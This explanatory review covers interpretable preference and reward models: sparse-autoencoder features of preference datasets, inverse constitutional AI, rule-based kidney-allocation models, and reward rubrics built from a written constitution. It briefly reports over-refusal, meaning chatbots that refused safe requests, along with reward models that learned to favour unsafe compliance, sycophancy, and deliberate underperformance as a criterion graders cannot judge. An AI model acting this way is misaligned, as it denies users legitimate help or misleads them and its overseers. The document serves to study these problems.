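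A reward model's final weights leave the same kind of choice, though Ye and colleagues did not study reward models. In a model with 4,096 final weights, the condition w′·C = 0 removes one direction in which the weights can vary and leaves 4,095. The subtraction formula gives the solution closest to the original weights, which is another tie-breaking rule based on size. In the padding example, that solution cut the reward for completeness, while the weights (2, −2) would meet the same condition and keep it. To choose between such edits, a developer can rewrite responses and check that adding padding no longer raises the score and that adding a missing step still does.

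## Describing what a preference dataset teaches

Rewriting responses and editing weights both start from a trained reward model. A developer can also look for problems in the comparisons before training on them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this and applies it to seven preference datasets, including PRISM, Community Alignment, Anthropic's data and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

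"What's In My Human Feedback?" distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference about a feature only if the two options sometimes differ in it. If a letting website always shows pairs of flats with the same rent, its records can't show whether tenants prefer lower rent, however much they care about money. If the flats differ in daylight, the records can measure a preference for daylight, and tenants express one if they choose the brighter flat more than half the time. A developer can work out what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to choose between the options.

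### From pairs of responses to named features

Movva and colleagues convert each response in a pair into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then represents the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive when the first response has more of it and negative when the second does. Choosing more features divides the differences more finely. On Community Alignment, going from 32 features to 128 raised the number of distinct ones from 24 to 72, but a larger share were near-duplicates.

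Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of what separates the responses, such as "uses emojis". To test the description, GPT-5-mini reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and marks which response fits the description better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues generate five descriptions per feature, keep the one with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if even that correlation could be due to chance. On average, they kept about 20 of the 32 features, compared with only about five when they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data. But fidelity averaged 0.33 with the autoencoder, so many of the descriptions capture only part of what activates the feature.

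The last step estimates how each feature relates to people's choices, using a separate logistic regression for each one:

P(first response wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Including ℓ keeps a feature from looking popular only because it makes responses longer.

Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that a response wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus its chance when the rival has more, with the length difference held constant. A change of −31 points therefore means that the response with more of the feature wins about 35% of the time and its rival about 65%. It does not mean that the feature lowers a response's chances from 50% to 19%.

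### Different datasets, conflicting preferences

PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction for starting conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM's responses came from many chatbots and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engages with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted to reflect diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or stress social justice. A developer would learn little about how people weigh competing values from pairs in which one response answers and the other declines to.

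The table shows some of the preferences people expressed. The Reddit dataset consists of pairs of comments and uses upvotes instead of individual choices.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Anthropic | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
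| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses narrative prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Anthropic's annotators favoured responses that refused harmful requests, while LMArena's users voted against refusals. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in Anthropic's data. These differences don't necessarily mean that the annotators have different tastes, because the prompts and available responses differ too. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the chatbot unpredictably.

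### How well the features account for people's choices

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features capture what matters by using them to predict choices, and measured the result by AUC, the area under the curve. If pair A is drawn at random from those the first response won, and pair B from those the second response won, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the first response a higher chance of winning in A than in B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

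Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 0.672, while a reward model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.766. Predicting choices from the full embeddings already produced about two-thirds of that gap, so using embeddings lost more than reducing them to 32 features did. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on Anthropic's data, so a list of features for Anthropic's data leaves out most of what a reward model could learn from it.

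Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively right answers, such as maths and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is right. Their method is therefore likely to miss how much annotators reward accuracy.

Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained in writing why they chose a response, and the method never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the features often concern things the annotators noticed. It is weaker evidence about what they liked, because the judge was told to ignore direction, so an annotator who praised the discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The inactive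 features were also an easy comparison, because the two responses barely differed on them.

### Relabelling the refusals

The refusal feature was the strongest predictor of losing on LMArena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where it was most active and found that one response usually declined a toxic request while the other complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. Because the method assigns every pair a value for each feature, the researchers could find the comparisons responsible and change them.

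They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Swapping 1,000 pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Accuracy on the benchmark's other categories, including maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

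A correlation in a dataset doesn't prove that a model trained on it will learn the same preference, but a reward model that scores 8.9% on safety, far below chance, has evidently learned to prefer the unsafe response. The correction raised the safety score, but not to the 94.2% scored by the public Skywork model discussed in the previous section. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward model, so they did not show that its users would receive safer answers.

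Swapping labels also overrules the people who voted. In one pair, the user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers. One chatbot wrote it as a dark comedy and the other refused. A developer might reasonably side with the voters, but a swap based on the feature's value would include that pair along with much worse ones. The same swaps change LMArena's public rankings, which depend on the votes. Of 30 chatbots, 16 gained or lost at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by 112, overtaking Gemini 1.5 Pro.

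For preferences that are a matter of taste, Movva and colleagues let the weight vary from person to person instead. Community Alignment's annotators disagreed most about whether responses should use prose or lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. Learning this one weight from 16 of a person's conversations raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by about 1.1 points. The gain is small, but personalising only this preference avoids tailoring responses to the person's politics, which a model that personalises everything at once might do.

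### A correct number with a misleading name

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Annotators seem to have rejected them for changing the subject. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one response recommended a black tuxedo, and the other put sustainability first and suggested renting. When a beginner asked how to build a website, one response began with the site's purpose and audience, and the other with the environmental impact of web hosting. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators didn't care about the environment or disliked hearing about it, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

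There were probably so many of these because of how the responses were produced. A model asked for four answers with diverse values will sometimes bring in a value that has nothing to do with the question. The regression can't account for this because it includes the response's features and length but nothing about the prompt. Adding the prompt to the embeddings made little difference to prediction on average, but on Anthropic's data, prompt-response interaction terms raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

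Annotators' attitudes may still have played some part. The effect varied with their politics and country, and the estimated spread between individuals implies that roughly one in ten would favour the responses that mentioned sustainability.

The correction depends on how the developer explains this feature. If the developer treated it like the refusals and swapped the labels, the reward model would learn to prefer the answer that lectures a beginner about web hosting. If the developer left the data alone, the reward model might penalize any mention of the environment, even in reply to someone choosing a heating system. Movva and colleagues recommend sampling responses that protect against the unwanted association, which here would mean adding prompts where sustainability is relevant. They did not test whether a reward model trained on Community Alignment makes this mistake.

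They raise a similar concern about the Anthropic data, where annotators disliked uncertainty and clarifying questions. A model may learn from this never to admit doubt, when it should learn to give a helpful answer where it can. Earlier research found that training on this data makes chatbots more overconfident.

### Asking a language model for the reasons

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) describe the data more directly. They show a language model one pair of responses at a time, tell it which response people chose, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar principles, keep one from each group, and have a language model apply each remaining principle to the whole dataset. The principles that best reproduce people's choices form a short list called a constitution, which a language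 model can then use to judge new pairs.

Such a list can capture preferences that the language model doesn't share. When Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a dataset of general preferences, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices on its own and with 66% when it followed a constitution derived from 65 pairs. With the original labels, the constitution brought no improvement, because GPT-4o already tended to agree with people. High agreement in that case is weak evidence that the principles are right, since the judge could have done just as well by ignoring them. The result also depends on which model reads the list, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing when given the same constitutions for the reversed labels.

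Findeis and colleagues also found conflicts between datasets. The principle of favoring neutrality over information agreed with 58% of the PRISM choices it applied to, but only 41% of those from Chatbot Arena. They caution that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that someone could pick whichever one supports a prejudice about a group of annotators. Their software displays this warning with every constitution it generates.

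Movva and colleagues compared the two methods using the ten strongest features or principles from each on each of five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of their own 50 features had a statistically significant relationship with people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The constitutions missed the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena and the effect of sustainability in Community Alignment because their principles tended to be broad, such as answering directly and with specifics. In a regression that included both sets, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found something the other missed. The principles did better on one safety dataset.

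Neither list says when a preference applies. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, dealt with part of this problem by giving each attribute a weight with two components:

weight in domain d = shared weight + adjustment for domain d.

The researchers had a language model propose attributes in eight domains, including travel, food, law and software, and compare the responses on each one. A penalty on the size of both components pushes many of them to zero, which keeps the explanation short. The resulting model predicted about 66% of people's choices, about as many as the best of the language models used as judges. A domain-specific adjustment could show that mentioning sustainability counts against a response less in travel advice than in software advice, but it would still average over relevant and irrelevant mentions within each domain.

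Calderon and colleagues also explained the choices of language models and reward models, and tested some of those explanations by using them to guide new responses. They had GPT-4o-mini write responses with the four attributes that mattered most to a particular judge, then had the judge compare these with ordinary responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the guided responses 86% of the time, counting ties as half, against 65% for responses guided by four random attributes. For the reward model QRM, the figures were 55% and 44%. The guided responses may have differed in other ways too, so this is a looser test than changing a single attribute, but it does show that the explanations identified something the judges reward.

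Their results for people are harder to interpret. Accuracy and factuality were among the most important attributes for GPT-4o but had no weight in the model of human choices, which gave high weights to clarity, authority and confidence. Calderon and colleagues suggest that readers without expertise reward responses that sound knowledgeable because they can't check the content. That may be right, but a penalty that pushes weights to zero will often keep one of several overlapping attributes and drop the rest. Expertise and depth of knowledge also had high weights, which may partly reflect a preference for accuracy.

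### Does it matter that the features are only correlated?

All three methods find attributes that accompany people's choices, but their developers all say that this doesn't establish why people made those choices. Movva and colleagues make the problem worse by using a separate regression for each feature. In the example of the flats, where brightness and quiet always went together, separate regressions on daylight and quiet would each give the full weight of 1. An operator reading both results would count the same preference twice. Movva and colleagues partly address this by entering the ten strongest features of each dataset into a joint regression, where 47 of 50 remained significant. They also found that LMArena's preference for sexual content persisted after they controlled for refusals.

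Their main answer is that a feature "need not be causal" for a model to learn it. This is a good answer to the question of what a dataset could teach, because a reward model is trained on the same correlations and has no other access to people's reasons. It doesn't help people decide what to correct. The refusals and the sustainability feature have similar effects on the win rate, and only reading the examples showed that they need different treatment.

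### Features that change from run to run

When Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the autoencoder for their study of memorisation, they found the published features for PRISM and Community Alignment difficult to reproduce, whichever embeddings and settings they tried. Many of their own features had almost the same description, such as "narrative paragraph format without bullet lists", "written as narrative paragraphs, not a list" and "written as continuous prose, not a list" for Community Alignment. To get more varied features, they also had to train the autoencoder to predict how well their reward models had memorised each pair.

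Movva and colleagues do not appear to have replied, but their paper contains two relevant checks on the Anthropic data. They repeated the procedure with a different embedding model and, separately, with a different random seed, then matched each feature to the one in the other run with the most similar description. The matches they print are close. For instance, "refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" corresponds to "refuses to provide harmful, offensive, or policy-violating content". But they print only five matches for each check, and neither check covers the two datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues had trouble with. Three of the five features in the random-seed check describe some way of not answering the question, and this overlap makes a close match easier to find.

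The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because the features that Verhoeven and colleagues eventually obtained for Community Alignment include sustainability, technological solutions, time management and luxury, all of which appear in the original list. Their extra training goal means this isn't a clean replication, but the overlap makes it unlikely that those features were accidents of a single run.

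Sparse autoencoders trained on the internal activity of neural networks have a similar problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across training runs with different random seeds carry most of the useful signal for prediction. The other features change between runs, but together they tend to cover the same region of the network's activity, which each run divides up differently.

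If the same happens with preference data, the explanation could change while the predictions stay the same. Suppose people prefer lists and are indifferent to length. One run might produce one feature for lists and another for length, and the regression would give them weights of 1 and 0. A second run might produce the features "lists plus length" and "lists minus length". Weights of 0.5 on each would give identical predictions because length cancels out, but an operator would read that people like both long responses with lists and short responses with lists.

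A developer can avoid some of this instability by testing the description instead of the feature. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark which response in each pair better fitted each of a set of descriptions, using 10,000 pairs per dataset. They then used those marks to estimate the change in win rate. Anyone can repeat that measurement without retraining the autoencoder. The result still depends on how the language model interprets each description, and the set omits any preference that the autoencoder never isolated.

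## Rule-based models of kidney allocation choices

People have to describe a neural network's features after the network produces them, and the descriptions can be wrong. Some options, however, come with a short list of named attributes. Patients waiting for a kidney, for instance, can be compared by how many dependents they have, how many years they have waited, and how many extra years of life they can expect from a transplant. A preference model for such options can be small enough for a person to read in full.

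In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) learned rule-based models from people's choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. They call a model cognitively faithful if it matches the steps a person takes to decide as well as the outcome.

### From interviews to a model

The design draws on *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about which patients should get a kidney and why. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, so a patient with three children ranked no higher than one with a single child. A weighted sum cannot express this, because if one child adds 2 points, three must add 6.

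Cousins and colleagues therefore replace each weight with a learned rule:

P(a over b) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)]).

Here aᵢ is patient a's value on attribute i, hᵢ is the rule that turns it into points, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A rule can be a straight line, a step or a curve that levels off, but it must not switch between rising and falling. If every rule is a straight line, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with one weight per attribute. The researchers also let one attribute, the context, change the rules for the others. For example, the model might have one rule for life expectancy for patients with dependents and another for patients without.

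They derive this form from axioms, which are simple statements about how choices should behave:

1. Swapping the order of two patients does not affect who gets the kidney.
2. The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival against whom the patient would win with that probability.
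4. The effect of changing two attributes follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

The first three axioms imply that every patient has a single score and that the probability of choosing one patient over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if A is chosen over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so A must be chosen over C 88% of the time. The fourth axiom makes the score a sum of separate rules. Relaxing it for the context attribute allows a different set of rules for each value of that attribute.

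The axioms are easier to debate than a fitted model, but people don't always obey them. Some interviewees counted how many attributes favoured each patient. Suppose A has 2 dependents, would gain 2 decades of life and has just joined the waiting list. B has 1 dependent, would gain 1 decade and has waited 4 years. C has no dependents, would gain 3 decades and has waited 2 years. By this count, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their models may describe an idealised version of a person's decisions, and ask whether an AI system should follow that version or the person's actual decisions.

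### Who chose, and how well the models predicted

The choices came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), in which people recruited online chose between pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Cousins and colleagues used data from 15 participants in the first study, who made about 383 choices each on average, and 40 in the second, who made about 330. They fitted a separate model to each person, training it on 70% of the choices and testing it on the rest.

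The researchers kept only pairs of patients whose attributes were chosen at random. This avoids the problem in the flats example, where daylight and quiet always went together. But random pairs cannot reveal preferences about values that never appear in them. Several interviewees gave weight to time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, and no patient in the second study had waited longer than four.

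The researchers also simulated five decision-makers with known rules. The table shows average accuracy on held-out choices.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

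Readability did not reduce accuracy here, since the learned rules did slightly better than both black-box models, the neural network and the random forest. But the weighted sum predicted real people's choices almost exactly as well as the rules did, so accuracy gives little reason to believe that those people used thresholds.

The simulations are better evidence that the method can find thresholds. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to patients with any dependents and another point to patients who had waited more than six years. The fitted model showed both thresholds, which the weighted sum could not. Real people may decide in ways that neither model can represent.

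### A rule worth disputing

Cousins and colleagues illustrate their method with one participant, P4. In P4's model, dependents and alcohol consumption matter most, and past crimes hardly matter. Having one dependent instead of none makes a much bigger difference than having two instead of one. Extra decades of life count only for patients with no dependents.

The last rule is easy to object to. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a patient with any dependents gets 2 points, and a patient without dependents gets 1 point for gaining at least 20 years of life. An operator who thinks extra life should count for everyone could also give that 1 point to patients with dependents who gain at least 20 years. The table shows the probability of choosing the first patient in each pair.

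| First patient | Second patient | Original rule | Edited rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent, gains 3 decades | 1 dependent, gains 1 decade | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 dependent, gains 1 decade | No dependents, gains 3 decades | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 dependent, gains 3 decades | No dependents, gains 3 decades | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The original rule gives equal priority to a parent who would gain thirty years of life and one who would gain ten. The edit fixes that, but it also increases the advantage of patients with dependents over those without. Because the model has so few rules, the operator can work out such side effects before making the change.

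Nobody showed the participants their models, so it is unknown whether P4 would endorse the original rule. P4's model predicted 78% of held-out choices and the weighted sum predicted 76%, with standard deviations of 5 and 4 points over repeated tests, so the evidence for the more complicated rule is weak. The study also gave each attribute only three possible values, which makes it hard to tell a threshold from gradually diminishing returns. A few dozen choices between patients who all have dependents but differ in life expectancy would test the disputed rule directly.

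Even an accurate rule leaves out the person's reason for it. Some interviewees in Keswani and colleagues' study counted heavy drinking against patients because it might damage the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for past conduct. Both views lead to the same rule, but evidence that a patient has stopped drinking would address only the first concern. The interviewees also disagreed about whether dependents and criminal records should count. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview, so a model fitted to someone's earlier choices may not match what that person thinks after reflection.

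### What a weighted sum can hide

A weighted sum may predict well and still misrepresent what matters. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study evaluators who rate an item on several criteria and also give it an overall score. They assume only that a higher rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score, and prove what can go wrong when analysts assume a simpler relationship.

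The apparent importance of each criterion can depend on which cases are in the data. Suppose a committee gives a priority score of 1 to patients who both have dependents and have waited a long time, and 0 to everyone else. The two criteria matter equally in this rule. The data contain 10 patients who meet both criteria, 10 who only have dependents and 40 who have only waited a long time. The best-fitting weighted sum gives dependents a weight of 0.44 and waiting a weight of 0.11. Dependents seem to matter four times as much, only because long waits without dependents were common. Adding a constant to the model and 10 patients who meet neither criterion narrows the gap, but the weights are still unequal, at 0.62 for dependents and 0.38 for waiting.

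A weighted sum can also get rankings wrong. A reviewer of scientific papers might prefer a paper rated 1 for soundness and 2 for contribution to one rated 2 and 1. A weighted sum can match this only by giving contribution more weight, and it must then also rank a paper rated 2 and 3 above one rated 3 and 2. But the reviewer may prefer the paper rated 3 and 2, because they look for a new idea in weak papers and careful work in strong ones.

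Replacing weights with thresholds or curves doesn't always help. Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences, any model that adds up separate rules will misrank at least a fixed fraction of all pairs, however many criteria there are. This result applies to the kidney model when it has no context attribute. They prove it for the worst case and don't establish how often people have such preferences.

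Their alternative starts from isotonic regression, which fits any function that never falls when a rating rises. It chooses the function f that minimises

average squared error + λ × average squared distance between f and the nearest weighted sum.

The function can take any shape that never falls when λ is 0, and must be a weighted sum when λ is infinite. The method tries a range of λ values and keeps the one that predicts best on a held-out quarter of the data. Kitch and Shah prove that it does nearly as well as linear regression when preferences are linear, and that with enough data its error shrinks to zero for any preferences that fit their assumption. However, this can take a lot of data. With six criteria, halving their bound on the error takes about 64 times as much.

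They tested the method on 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019, each with ratings for six criteria. Its squared error in predicting overall ratings was 0.217, compared with 0.245 for linear regression. Most of that error came from differences between reviewers that no single function could predict. The part due to fitting the wrong function fell by about two-thirds, from an estimated 0.041 to 0.013. The method would therefore improve predictions only a little, but it could help an analyst a good deal in learning what guests value. With the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two made a large difference to the overall rating, while raising it from four to five made almost none.

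In 75,859 reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, one more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to a paper's overall rating when its other ratings were low and about 1.2 when they were high. A weighted sum would not have shown this difference, because it gives each criterion a fixed weight.

The flexible function is harder to read, though. Three criteria with four levels each have 64 combinations, which fit in a one-page table. The hotel data have six criteria with five levels each, or 15,625 combinations, so an operator can only look at selected slices or summaries. A developer may have to choose between a model that people can read in full and one that describes their preferences correctly.

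### The difficulty of finding the attributes

All these methods start with a list of attributes. In *How Hard is it to Explain Preferences Using Few Boolean Attributes?*, Anzinger, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask how hard it is to find the attributes from people's rankings alone. A Boolean attribute is one that an option either has or lacks. For example, a restaurant either accepts credit cards or doesn't. Each person cares about some of the attributes and prefers options that have more of them. The task is to decide whether k attributes can explain every ranking.

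For one or two attributes, a computer can decide this in linear time, so the work grows in proportion to the number of people. With three or more attributes, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also lead to fast solutions for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as unsolved on 28 November. The problem remains NP-complete even if each person compares only two options, as in most preference data.

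The proof uses a well-known NP-complete puzzle, which is to decide whether points joined by lines can each be given one of three colours so that joined points always differ. Anzinger and colleagues turn each point into an option and each colour into an attribute, and add comparisons that force each of these options to have exactly one attribute. For each line, one person prefers the first point to the second and another prefers the reverse. Neither preference would be possible if both points had the same attribute. Three attributes can therefore explain the rankings only if three colours can solve the puzzle.

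Explaining real preferences may still be feasible. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many others may be easy. It also concerns exact explanations, while practical methods accept some errors because people are inconsistent. If the attributes of each option are already known, a computer can try every set of attributes that a person might care about. Four attributes give only 16 sets, so NP-completeness is no obstacle to models like those in the kidney study, but 50 attributes give about a quadrillion.

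Anzinger and colleagues also give a method for finding unknown attributes that works in principle when there are few options. But with ten options, it might need about 2 to the power of 1,000 steps per person, far more than any computer could run. A developer who has to discover the attributes therefore has no general guarantee of finding the shortest explanation in a reasonable time. Any attributes the method finds will also lack names, so somebody has to work out what the options that share each one have in common.

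### Decision trees

People can also read a decision tree in full. It uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sushi is oily, to sort options into groups, and all options in a group receive the same score. *DT-PBO* (2026) introduces a way to learn such trees directly from comparisons. For each possible question, the method counts the comparisons in which the answer is yes only for the winner, subtracts those in which it is yes only for the loser, and divides the absolute difference by the total number of comparisons. It puts the question with the highest result first, then repeats the process within each branch, using only comparisons where both options fall in that branch.

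Earlier methods often trained trees on the differences between two options. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) point out that such trees give a difference of the same size equal importance everywhere on the scale. They also show when one option beats another but not which options are best overall. A tree that scores each option separately avoids both problems.

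The researchers behind *DT-PBO* compared their trees with less readable models on two datasets.

| Task | Model | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi preferences | Decision tree | 88.8% |
| Sushi preferences | Gaussian process | 89.5% |
| Urgency of patients' messages | Language model and decision tree | 69.9% |
| Urgency of patients' messages | Language model alone | 65.0% |

A Gaussian process predicts an option's score from the scores of similar options, which gives a smooth function but no rules to read. The tree was nearly as accurate on the sushi data. On the patients' messages, the tree was more accurate than the language model that the researchers ran themselves, though an earlier study had reached 73% by fine-tuning a language model on the comparisons. The tree's accuracy fell from 84.0% on the training data to 69.9% on new messages, so some of its questions probably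 reflect chance patterns in the training data. The researchers pruned the tree in their main diagram to make it readable and put the full version in an appendix.

A tree gives all options in the same group the same score, so it cannot rank them against each other. In simulated tests, *DT-PBO* performed well when preferences changed abruptly but poorly when they varied smoothly over many attributes.

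### Where the attribute list runs out

The sushi data list each item's ingredients and oiliness, but a patient's message is free text, so the researchers first had a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, propose features and extract them from each message and the patient's records. The tree built from these features puts patients first if their case calls for action and they have breathing trouble and chest pain. A clinician can read that rule and challenge it. But if the language model overlooks a patient's description of chest pain, the tree will apply a sensible rule to the wrong facts, and inspecting the tree won't reveal the mistake.

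Chatbot responses pose the same problem. A language model can propose attributes for them, or a developer can write a rubric, but a person or model still has to judge how well each response meets each criterion, and the readable part of the preference model covers only what happens after that judgement.

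## Building a reward from a written rubric and changing its weights

A rubric is a written list of separately scored criteria. If a chatbot's reward is a weighted sum of those scores, a developer can see how much each criterion counts and change its weight before training, without collecting new judgements from people. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a reward from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its chatbot Claude should behave. They then changed some of the weights and measured how three open models behaved after training.

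### Earlier rewards with named parts

ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Nadaf analysed, is an early example. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict ratings on 19 named objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network uses the prompt to divide a total weight of 1 among the objectives, so safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted just enough of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the RewardBench benchmark, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on the same language model scored 83.6. An operator can read ArmoRM's weights for any one prompt, but the rule that sets them is itself a neural network.

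Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used narrower criteria in OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wrote true-or-false statements such as "Response contains a short apology" and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. They then added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score of an ordinary reward model. They generated responses of known quality and fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked them as OpenAI's safety rules required. For a request the chatbot should refuse, a brief, polite refusal had to rank first, a judgemental refusal lower, and a response containing the forbidden content last.

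The table shows how human evaluators judged chatbots trained in three ways.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules made the chatbot slightly less safe but greatly reduced needless refusals. An earlier chatbot trained on the human labels had refused every safe request in the test set, because the data contained too few refusals that annotators had ranked low. OpenAI had to repair the data to fix this, whereas a developer using rules can write a rule against refusing safe requests.

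In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score ten concepts, including honesty and readability, and to compute the reward from those scores alone. As in ArmoRM, the weights depend on the prompt. Labelling every concept for every pair of responses is expensive, so the method selects the labels likely to reduce the model's uncertainty most. The concept scores improved faster this way than with randomly chosen labels, while accuracy in predicting preferences stayed about the same. But the researchers created the preferences by adding up the ten concepts, so the experiment doesn't show that ten concepts are enough to describe what people prefer. They also warn that this kind of model can leak information, in which case a score labelled "honesty" may reflect something besides honesty.

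Developers have since used longer checklists, often written for a particular prompt, as in Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*. Gaebler and colleagues aimed for a single rubric covering most of what a general-purpose chatbot should and shouldn't do.

### From a constitution to 89 criteria

Claude Opus 4.7 divided the constitution into sections and wrote criteria for each. Every criterion has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale with a description of each level, and notes for the grader. One criterion, "Firm under seemingly compelling arguments", covers attempts to talk the model into breaking an absolute prohibition. A response scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers slightly, and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive.

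Over several rounds of revision, Gaebler and colleagues tried to make each criterion describe a single behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. They split a criterion for political balance into two, which score how fully a response argues the liberal side and the conservative side. On a single scale, a response that argues both sides well would get the same middle score as one that argues neither. They also dropped criteria that a grader couldn't judge from the available information, such as deliberate underperformance. A grader can't tell from a single response how well the model could have done.

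The finished rubric has 329 criteria, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful. Many describe situations that rarely arose in the experiments, so the researchers used only 89. They kept a criterion if its scores in at least one experiment varied as much as those of a yes-or-no criterion that applies to 10% of responses. They also kept every criterion whose weight they planned to change.

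### Scoring sycophancy and discrimination

For 86 of the 89 criteria, the grader reads the response and compares it with worked examples. This doesn't work for sycophancy or discrimination. Praise for a good poem isn't sycophantic, and a woman who applies for a job may deserve a low rating. The grader needs to know whether the chatbot would have answered differently if the user had expressed no opinion, or if nothing had identified the applicant as a woman. The remaining three criteria therefore use a comparison:

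1. A language model rewrites the prompt to remove the user's opinion or the person's demographic details, keeping everything relevant to the task.
2. The chatbot answers the rewritten prompt without having seen the original.
3. The grader compares the substance of the two answers, ignoring tone and length, and scores the difference from 0 to 4.

For sycophancy, the grader also records the direction of the difference. The score counts as sycophancy if the original answer is closer to what the user wants to hear, and as "performative independence" if it is further away. Penalising both avoids rewarding a chatbot for contradicting its users.

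These rewrites change the prompt to test whether the chatbot's judgement changes, whereas RewardExplainer's change the response. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently by chance, so one comparison is weak evidence, and the method relies on averaging over many.

### Fitting the starting weights

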